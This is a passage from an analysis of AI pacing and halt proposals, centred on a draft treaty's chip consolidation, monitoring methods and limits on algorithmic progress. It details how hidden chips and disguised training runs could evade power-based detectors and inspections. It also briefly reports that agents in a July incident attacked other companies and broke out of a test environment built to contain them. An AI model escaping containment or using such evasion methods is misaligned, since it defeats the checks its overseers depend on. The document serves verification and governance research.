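| Duration | Weeks or months at a time, longer if safeguards are inadequate | Until development can safely resume, perhaps decades |
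| Who decides | Companies and evaluators at first, and later national governments | The United States and China, by consensus |

A limit based on a model's abilities can allow harmless models that a fixed ban would stop, and officials can adjust it as they learn more. But unlike a limit on computation, it requires either a model to examine or a reliable forecast of what the model will do.

The proposals also differ on who bears the burden of proof. Under Amodei's plan, the government would need grounds to call a risk unacceptable before blocking a model. Altman and Brockman would instead have developers show that their safeguards are sufficient. If regulators applied this literally, and no developer could yet prove its safeguards adequate for a stronger model, frontier development would stop. MIRI and OpenAI would then disagree mainly about what counts as proof. Lifland thinks the science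 of risk assessment is still too weak for regulators to avoid disputed judgements, though he would rather the government make them than the companies.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Other critics think even pacing goes too far. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (2026), accusing established companies of shaping the rules to suit themselves. Large companies can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than small ones. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without losing their commercial advantage. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, and the leader stays ahead if every company slows down equally.

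However, the waiting period and the power to block models would most restrict whichever company had the strongest model. Mowshowitz also notes that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and does not want compliance to protect companies from being sued. A company trying to escape its obligations would be unlikely to ask for either. Karpf distrusts Amodei too, but he thinks unregulated competition would produce the worst outcomes. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A halt might also favour the leading companies, since companies could keep selling their existing models while nobody could train a better one.

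### Whether tests give warning and developers act on it

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, lists three things that make AI development safer: progress on safety methods, the ability to judge risk, and the ability to hold back when necessary. A fixed ban is meant to work even if people judge risk badly. Pacing depends on developers testing for danger while they can still contain a model, and stopping when they find it.

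The July incident offers some support for both sides. While its agents were still too weak to do catastrophic damage, OpenAI learned that they would attack other companies, which is the kind of warning Amodei is counting on. But the agents broke out of a test environment built to contain them. A far more capable model might do catastrophic damage while evaluators were still testing whether it was dangerous.

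Better access for evaluators would help but would not remove the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows some of the difficulties, although it concerned the speed of research rather than the danger of a particular model. METR's staff had extensive access and could freely publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

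Forecasts would be a fairer test of pacing than explanations after the fact. Before a company finishes training a model, evaluators could record which dangerous abilities they expect it to have, including after reinforcement learning, and later compare their forecast with the results. A long run of accurate forecasts would strengthen the case for pacing. If a model developed a dangerous ability that nobody had predicted, MIRI would have a better case for a limit set well below the frontier.

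OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay show that companies will sometimes interrupt training. But both interruptions were limited, and neither shows that a company would hold back for years while its rivals continued. Companies could make their promises easier to check by announcing in advance which test results would make them stop and what they would need to show before restarting. A law could compel them, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported at the end of November that AI legislation in the United States had largely stalled.

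## Whether the world's AI chips can be found and gathered

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training only for chips they know about. The draft treaty would therefore require every member country to find its AI chips, move them into declared and monitored facilities, and track each new chip from the factory to one of those facilities. Scher and colleagues call this consolidation, and much of the rest of their plan depends on it.

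### How consolidation would work

Article V applies to any "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second (faster than internet connections outside data centres), or if they work together on a task. Three standard eight-H100 servers in the same building would count.

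For existing chips, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. Owners declare their clusters to their own government.
2. Within 120 days, each government gives the Coalition Technical Body a register of its clusters. The register lists where the chips are, their type and number, how they are connected and, where available, their serial numbers. The government updates it at least every 90 days.
3. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually stay where they are, under private ownership, with added security and monitoring equipment. If inspectors cannot secure a building, its chips have to move.
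4. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents send their chips to a larger monitored site and keep using them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do. Governments could also buy the chips.
5. Anyone who wants to move chips gives 14 days' notice and waits for approval, and inspectors may watch the transfer. Broken chips count as working ones until officials certify their destruction.

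Article VI covers new chips. Inspectors would track them from the manufacture of the processor and its memory through testing, packaging, assembly and sale, until they are installed in a declared facility. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also cap yearly production to keep any country from stockpiling chips before leaving the agreement.

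### Why the line is at sixteen chips

The H100's 990 trillion operations a second are for 16-bit numbers, and it is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. The drafters assume 8-bit training at 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Each chip then contributes about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP a second, and sixteen contribute about 1.6 × 10^16. The time sixteen chips need to reach each limit is

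10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

With sixteen undeclared H100s, someone could take a week to reach the level of training compute that requires approval, but would need two years to reach the level that the treaty bans. With 100,000 H100s, reaching the banned level would take 2.8 hours.

The limit is set in terms of computing speed, so fewer chips are needed to reach it as chips get faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026 with the combined capacity of 23 million H100s. That is an average of 3.9 H100-equivalents per chip, so one server with eight average chips would have almost twice the permitted capacity. Inspectors would therefore have to look for single servers, whereas in 2025 an owner needed three H100 servers to become subject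 to the rule.

### What inspectors could see

Scher and colleagues would begin with the largest clusters, which can reach the limits fastest and are the easiest to find. An appendix to the treaty sets out the timetable.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registration | Most useful ways to find undeclared clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records, inspections |
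| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records, inspections |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Sales records, inspections, informants, watching the black market |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, informants, watching the black market, undercover purchases |

This timetable conflicts with Article V, which gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster. A government that followed the appendix could still be looking for clusters of 16 to 100 chips long after that deadline, which would break the treaty. Diplomats could fix this by writing the stages into the article. The drafters consider this in their notes but warn that staging would give states more opportunities to hide chips.

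The day-1 deadline also depends on preparation. Scher and colleagues assume that governments already know where their larger clusters are when the agreement begins, and have people ready to go to the big data centres and stop anyone from carrying chips away.

Satellites work well for finding large sites because the computers produce so much heat that they need cooling equipment visible from above. A facility with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts, enough to need large cooling towers or water chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that such a facility could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, where a cooling tower would be unusual, since only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have one. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air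 conditioning. A program that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size.

Electricity records become less useful in much the same way. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Inspectors could visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre, but not the millions of businesses that use as much power as 100 H100s.

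For smaller clusters, they would have to rely on records and inspectors. Chipmakers and server companies know who bought their products. Baker and colleagues (2025) add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that data centres need many other specialised components, so the suppliers' records could also reveal a hidden site. Inspectors could compare a building with its plans to look for secret rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Software that reports a chip's location would help less, because owners could decline to install it.

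All these methods work less well against a government that is trying to hide chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a concealed facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 130 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce at least that much, so a state might be able to power a secret site off the public grid. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, judge the seabed a less attractive hiding place than an underground site or a disguised industrial building, though they do not dismiss the risk.

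The estimate that satellites can detect data centers with as few as 10,000 H100s comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones. Once a suspicious building is spotted, inspectors still have to go inside, and the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory.

### How many chips governments would have to find

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The two governments on the Executive Council could therefore find most of the world's AI chips by questioning companies under their own jurisdiction.

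Scher and colleagues expect most chips to be registered quickly, although most clusters would take longer. They base this on a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers from Pilz and colleagues' *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The dataset comes from public information, so it is a reasonable guide to commercial clusters but not to ones that a state has hidden.

Tracing chips to an owner is easier than tracing them to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the facilities housing only 15%. They think outsiders could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. A government could do better, since it can demand records that researchers don't see.

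Researchers can also estimate the computing capacity of large foreign sites from the outside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* profile uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company statements to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. Nobody was hiding the site, but this is the kind of check the United States would want to make on a Chinese declaration.

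The stock of AI chips to be found is growing quickly. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, about 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold was sold in the past twelve months. Inspectors would benefit from having recent sales records for those chips, but after another year of such growth they would have about 2.5 times as much computing power to find.

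The boom has also made the largest sites easier to spot. The capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest is now SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, which implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. At the speed the drafters assume, it could pass the treaty's strict limit in about 15 minutes. Inspectors could easily find Colossus 2, but that would be of little use unless they could also tell what its chips were doing.

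### Smuggled chips

The best evidence on chips that people want to hide comes from smuggling into China. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Scher and colleagues put the total smuggled at between 100,000 and 1 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. An earlier study from the think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone.

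Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. It added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, which are fairly close for estimates of an illegal trade.

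In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that sent them on to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court.

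Epoch AI guesses that investigators and reporters detect about a quarter of the smuggling, though it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If the guess is right, large numbers of chips have disappeared despite an active American ban. But selling these chips is legal inside China, so the Chinese police had little reason to look for them. Under the treaty, the police would have to look, and dealers would have more to fear.

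Customs records can reveal smuggling without showing inspectors which buildings to visit. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference suggests that about $3 billion worth of servers reached China without Malaysia recording them as exports there.

This uncertainty would cause trouble even if China were honest. If it declared 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, the evidence so far would fit both a complete declaration and one that held back another million. Estimates of its total stock are also uncertain. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analyst estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents from the work that Chinese AI companies need to do, while a colleague who counted chips got 2.7 million. Both totals include computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The analyst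 warns that both could be wrong, and an error of only 4% would be enough to conceal a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### How long the supply chain will stay narrow

Tracking new chips is easier because so few factories can make them. TSMC fabricates about 90% of the most advanced processors, using ASML's lithography machines to print the circuits. Most AI chips come from a manufacturing process that probably only two or three of TSMC's plants support. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could monitor each of these stages and compare the numbers. For example, if a plant made more memory than the declared chips contained, inspectors would know that some of it was unaccounted for.

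China's own industry is the main exception. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, and many of the chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

These figures should ease worries about China winning a race, but they are less reassuring for verifying a treaty. Huawei could equip a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents with less than an eighth of its 2026 production. Watching factories in Taiwan would not reveal this, so American inspectors would need access to SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, and to Chinese memory plants.

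Koopmanschap and Barten do not expect the supply chain to spread out in the next few years. They consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complicated. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. The draft treaty would help keep the supply chain concentrated, since any transfer of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the Council's consent. But a halt might last for decades, and nobody has good evidence about how concentrated the industry will be after 2030.

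If better training methods let people build dangerous AI with older and simpler chips, a secret chip factory would become more practical. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the factory would still be bigger and more visible than the data centre it supplied.

### Whether the missing chips would matter

Scher and colleagues argue that governments should find existing chips even if new production will soon far outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring, not on their share of the total. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, because some owners would refuse and the American and Chinese governments would each suspect the other of cheating.

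This is a good answer, but it sets a very high standard for their own plan. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, the whole stock was about 22 million. Governments could have gathered more than 99% of it and still missed 100,000. Those 100,000 would be enough to repeat a run the size of the largest in 2025, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in about two months. A hidden cluster of 10,000 would need about 19 months. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think the rest of enforcement depends on finding hidden chips. If that search fails, inspectors can monitor only the chips that owners choose to show them.

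MIRI replies that a secret project would have to escape every method of detection at once. It would need a building, electricity, cooling, chips that somebody once sold, and technicians and researchers who all keep quiet. Scher and colleagues expect informants to come forward even from carefully compartmentalised state projects, because governments would sign such a treaty only when fear of AI was widespread. They also thought in 2025 that large secret state facilities probably did not exist yet, which is one of their reasons for acting soon.

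A hidden stock of chips would also lose value over time. Companies typically use AI chips for only a few years, and a violator could not replace old ones if tracking of new chips worked. The violator would have to go well beyond the treaty's limit, which MIRI deliberately set low. How much time this gives inspectors depends on how quickly training methods improve and whether a violator could spread one training run over many small clusters.

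The plan looks strong enough to stop companies and criminals from hiding chips, since they would have to evade their own government as well as foreign inspectors. It is much weaker against a government that sets chips aside before the agreement starts, intimidates informants and vetoes inspections. Such a government probably could not hide a modern frontier data centre with a million H100-equivalents, but it might hide a tenth or a hundredth of that. Its rival would have to decide whether to accept that uncertainty.

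### Destroying the chips instead

Scher and colleagues write that gathering AI chips in declared places is currently the only feasible way to monitor them, short of destroying them all. Today's chips lack the security features inspectors would need to monitor them reliably from a distance.

Destroying the chips would lengthen the breakout time, since a violator would first have to rebuild the chip industry. The drafters still prefer to keep the chips, because they think monitoring is feasible and are not convinced that the extra time would justify giving up everything people use AI chips for.

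Destroying chips would also do little about hidden ones, since officials can only destroy the chips they have found. Owners would have more reason to hide their chips if they expected to lose them than if they could keep using them in a monitored building. And a secret cluster would give its owner a greater advantage once everyone else's chips were gone.

As a less drastic fallback, MIRI mentions banning the production of new AI chips if inspectors cannot track them. Inspectors would then only have to confirm that a small number of factories had closed or were making other products, and could leave existing data centres running. The world would lose the benefits of newer chips, but violators would have no source of replacements. Their hidden chips would become obsolete or break down along with the rest, so the inspectors' task would get easier each year.

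## Whether inspectors can tell what chips are doing

Inspectors who have found a data centre still have to work out what its chips are doing. The same chip can run an old model, which the draft treaty permits, or train a new one, which it may forbid, and both jobs use the same basic arithmetic. Article VII would require owners to accept continuous checks on how they use every declared cluster. The checks are meant to distinguish training from inference, which is a separate and easier task than distinguishing harmless inference from dangerous inference.

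Owners also have secrets to protect. Inspectors could learn most by reading the code and data on the chips, but these may include a company's model weights, its customers' conversations or military plans. Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that some governments might come to guard this information as closely as the location of their nuclear weapons. Researchers therefore look for ways to detect a large training run while learning as little else as possible.

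Scher and Thiergart's survey dates from November 2024, and Article VII lists many of the same methods. They estimated how much development each one needed:

| Method | What inspectors would do | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth limits | Restrict the data that can pass between small groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Power signatures | Compare power use with recordings of permitted work | High | Under 2 years |
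| Reruns | Repeat parts of a declared job and compare the results | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure monitoring hardware | Use a tamper-proof processor to log or restrict a chip's work | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Shutdown | Cut the power and confirm that it stays off | High | Under 1 year |

### How little chip time can go unexplained

An owner could try to show that their chips spent so much time on permitted work that too little was left for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The treaty's low limit makes this method very demanding. At the speed the drafters assume, 10,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, so inspectors would have to account for all but 0.3% of the chips' time over a year. At a site as large as Colossus 2, the margin would be about 0.003%.

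The records are unlikely to be that exact. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10^25 FLOP in theory may take 1.5 × 10^25 in practice.

Much of the research also concerns larger violations. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the treaty's limit. Accounting that could expose a project of that size could still miss a smaller one that the treaty bans.

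### Inspectors and cameras

Inspectors can do much of the monitoring without new technology. They can count chips, check serial numbers and watch what enters and leaves the building. They can use cameras to confirm that nobody adds chips, modifies them or rewires the connections between them. The United States already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

None of this reveals what the chips are calculating. Inspectors would have to read the code to find out, and Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors might struggle to confirm that the code they see is the code that is running. Inspectors could live on site and have little contact with their own governments to protect secrets.

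Employees are another source of information. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers" of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. Governments could start using these before the other three, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal team.

### Slowing the connections between chips

Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange updates to its weights. Inference can run on much smaller groups of chips, and little more than text has to pass between groups. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods.

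This would need only existing network equipment, cameras and physical inspections, and inspectors would not need to see any code. It would also avoid the accounting problem, because the chips could not work together efficiently on a large training run, whatever their owner declared. Scher and Thiergart thought it might be one of the most effective methods if governments needed verification soon.

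A strict limit could block some permitted uses, such as models that process images or video. It would also work less well if developers learned to train models with less communication. This is one reason the treaty restricts research on training across scattered sites.

However, the suggested pod size does not fit the treaty's limits. In 22 hours, a pod of 128 H100s could reach the level that requires approval, and in three months it could reach the banned level. A pod of 128 average 2026 Nvidia chips could reach the banned level in a little over three weeks. The pods would have to be much smaller, or inspectors would need a second way to check the work inside each one.

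### Measuring power

Researchers made progress on power measurement in 2026. During training, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so their power use rises and falls regularly. Power use during inference is less regular. Inspectors can measure power by clamping a sensor around a cable, without relying on the owner's equipment.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter measuring a whole facility's power use. Their detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms 1% of the time. They then tested eight kinds of disguise. The most effective hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small training experiments, this disguise required 93–267% more computation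 to get the same result. That much extra computation would deter a company, but a government that expected a decisive advantage might accept it.

The detector recognises a rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm also sets it off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

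*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested Scher and Thiergart's power signatures on a real chip. Inspectors would first record a chip's power use while it did permitted work, using temporary access to the code to confirm what was running. They would then monitor only the power use and investigate anything that looked different.

Kimpson put a sensor on the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The detector was built using only examples of permitted work, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When Kimpson ran it continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Two earlier studies used detectors built from examples of both permitted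 work and training. They were right 97–98% of the time, but their detection rates fell to between 43% and 88% against some disguises.

The method depends on an accurate and complete reference recording. If the recording omits some permitted work, the monitor will sound its alarm constantly and inspectors will notice. But a corrupted recording can cause the monitor to miss training without any sign of a fault.

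Results from one chip also don't show how the method would work in a data centre. If 10,000 chips each had a sensor and produced false alarms at the rate Kimpson saw, inspectors would get more than 1,000 an hour. That rate is unreliable because it is based on a single false alarm, but inspectors would clearly need a way to combine signals from many chips. The test model was also thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

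### Checking the owner's records

An owner could keep a detailed log of each training run, including the code, the data and saved copies of the model. Inspectors would pick parts of the run, repeat them on other chips and see whether the results matched. This takes much less computing than the original run.

Random checks can be powerful. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

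1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance of finding a false one, however many records there were. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation in its design for a device that would stop owners from rewriting their records later.

The device would sit on a data centre's connections to the outside world and compute a hash of everything that passed through. A hash is a short fingerprint that lets someone check a piece of data without revealing it. The owner would keep the data, and inspectors would receive only the hashes. If inspectors later challenged a record, the owner would have to send data matching that record's hash to a secure facility for checking. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as employing a small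 team of engineers for a few months.

The design makes it harder to take the results of secret work out of a data centre, but it does not directly detect the work. MIRI would regard that as a serious gap, since a superintelligence could be dangerous before anyone moved it out of the building.

Reruns would also require a data centre that both governments trust to reveal only whether the records matched. Baker and colleagues list building even a small one among the unsolved problems. Exact repetition is difficult too, because AI computations do not always give identical results when run twice.

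### Mechanisms built into chips

A secure processor inside an AI chip, or sealed in a box beside it, could record the chip's work, block forbidden work or require a regularly renewed licence. If these mechanisms were good enough, chips might not have to be kept in monitored buildings. Article VII would also allow devices that let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify their use.

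Both governments would have to believe that nobody had tampered with such hardware. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which found that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Once a chip is in use, engineers cannot repair the flaws these checks are meant to find.

In 2024, Aarne, Fist and Withers of CNAS estimated that mechanisms able to withstand covert cheating by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Less secure versions might take only months. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress, so they applied the same estimate from that date, giving "two to five additional years". This moved the earliest date for the secure mechanisms from 2026 to late 2027. Fitting them to existing chips would take another one or two years, if governments were already tracking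 the chips.

The US Congress is considering a much more modest requirement. The Chip Security Act, which negotiators were discussing in November 2026 as a possible part of the annual defence bill, would require some way of detecting whether exported AI chips have been smuggled. Chips might reveal their approximate location by responding to signals, but periodic audits could be enough. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the Act does not require the audits to be unannounced.

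The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

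Even if Congress passes the bill, it will do little for Article VII. The bill concerns where chips are, not what they are doing, and it covers exports, while most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. A campaign page supporting the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, also quotes a clause saying the bill does not require kill switches, which Article VII would allow.

### What several years of work might achieve

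In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Verification would require purpose-built monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had inspected and trusted. The researchers deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including rapid improvement in algorithms and efficient training across scattered sites. Scher is a co-author, so the forecast is not independent of MIRI.

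Baker and colleagues are also hopeful about the long run, because they found a plausible solution to every obstacle they identified. But until researchers make substantial progress, they expect chip owners to be able to get around chip features, network taps and power sensors.

Inspectors would catch more violations by combining several methods. If three independent methods each missed 20% of violations, only 0.8% would escape all three. In practice the methods might all miss the same violations, since one government could control the building, the staff and the records.

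### Switching off chips that inspectors cannot check

Article VII includes a fallback in case these methods are not ready in time. If the Coalition Technical Body decides it cannot get enough assurance about some chips, their owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep confirming that they stay off. Inspectors can largely do this by measuring power use, without learning any secrets.

Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that governments could control known chips even if the training limit falls much further. Each chip would be in a known building where someone could cut the power from one place. The rule also gives owners a reason to help develop better monitoring, since they could otherwise lose the use of their chips.

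But a shutdown could be very expensive and might interrupt services that people rely on. The American and Chinese governments could also use their vetoes to protect their own data centres, which makes the rule weakest for the two countries with the most computing power.

### Military and intelligence sites

Article VII lets the Technical Body treat sensitive sites differently. Foreign inspectors might have less physical access to a military data centre and rely more on automated monitoring. Scher and colleagues accept that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but still insist on checks that these sites are not doing forbidden work. They acknowledge that other members might consider the arrangement unfair.

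This concession makes the agreement easier to sign, but it replaces inspectors with the technology that is least ready. A government planning to cheat would probably prefer a military site, where it already controls access and can punish leaks. Bandwidth limits might help because they require no access to code, though someone would still have to check the cables. Otherwise, the Technical Body would have to apply the shutdown rule to military chips, which the draft does not exempt.

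### What carries over from nuclear inspections

Scher and colleagues compare Article VII to the safeguards of the IAEA, which checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. The agency operates more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and has placed over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. Inspectors could similarly use cameras and seals to show that nobody had moved a chip or opened a server.

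Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, and enriching it leaves particles that they can collect with a swab and analyse months later. But a chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as after a day of answering customers' questions. Inspectors may therefore find no evidence afterwards unless they monitor the work as it happens or obtain reliable records.

The politics also differ, because IAEA safeguards mainly restrict countries without nuclear weapons, while Article VII would put foreign inspectors inside the data centres of the two leading AI powers. The American–Soviet missile treaties are again a closer precedent. For thirteen years under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could wait outside certain former missile factories and weigh, and sometimes X-ray, large vehicles as they left. They did not need to go inside, because a missile had to leave by road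 or rail before anyone could deploy it. A trained AI model, by contrast, can be sent out over a network or used without leaving the data centre.

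## Whether better algorithms and AI researchers would defeat the limits

Even if inspectors could find every chip and tell what it was doing, a limit on computation would hold down models' abilities only while training methods stayed the same. As methods improve, a dangerous model that needs an illegal amount of computation to train today may be trainable within the legal limit a few years later.

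### How fast the limit would weaken

The threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given ability, which Scher and colleagues assume, comes from a 2024 study of past language models by Ho and colleagues. If a model needs *C* FLOP today, the limit is *L*, and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the model will fit under the limit after

log(*C*/*L*) ÷ log(*r*) years

A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today needs 100 times the treaty's upper limit. If the compute required fell threefold each year, the model would fit under that limit after about 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3), or about 2.1 years if it fell ninefold each year.

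| Computation needed today | Years until it fits under 10^24 FLOP (threefold / ninefold) | Years until it fits under 10^22 FLOP (threefold / ninefold) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 / 1.0 | 6.3 / 3.1 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4.2 / 2.1 | 8.4 / 4.2 |
| 2 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly the largest runs of 2026 | 6.9 / 3.5 | 11.1 / 5.6 |

The last column matters because nobody has to report a run below 10^22 FLOP.

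The ninefold rate is a guess, but a reasonable one to plan for. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's training methods are improving two to three times as fast as they used to. If the old rate was threefold a year, doubling the speed makes it ninefold (3 × 3) and tripling the speed makes it 27-fold. At the 27-fold rate, the 10^26 model would come under the limit in 1.4 years. Cotra's estimate covers one company and depends on a simple model of how research works.

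To give the same protection, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to shrink at the same pace. It would fall from 16 H100s to one after two and a half years at the threefold rate, or after 15 months at the ninefold rate.

This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips. Even a ban that some researchers evaded would help a great deal against gradual progress. If illegal research moved at a tenth of the old speed, the 4.2 years would become 42.

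Sudden progress is harder to guard against. Scher and colleagues say that with a steady threefold improvement, governments would have plenty of warning that the agreement was becoming unstable, but with a major discovery they might have almost none. They expect that much better methods exist, because people learn from far less data than AI models do. They also worry about alternatives to deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that today's frontier models depend on. If an alternative worked with few chips, the agreement would not hold.

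### Keeping track of the researchers

Under Article IX, each member country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working near the forbidden areas, tells them where the boundaries are and punishes violations. The agency would also give researchers a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident.

American and Chinese officials would check on one another's researchers. They could interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work on something close to it, and keep track of where those people are employed. They could also place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as companies that did AI research before the ban.

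The plan depends on there being few important researchers. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors in the published credits for six companies' models. After allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimated that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Perhaps a few hundred of them are critical. David Luan, who then ran Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget.

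About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Wider groups are too large to manage. The main hardware companies employ around a million people, and millions or tens of millions more have some technical knowledge of AI.

Interviewing the central group would be easy enough. One hundred interviewers, each seeing one person a week, could interview 5,000 people in a year. Interviewing the conference attendees would take about 1,400 interviewers, which two large governments could afford.

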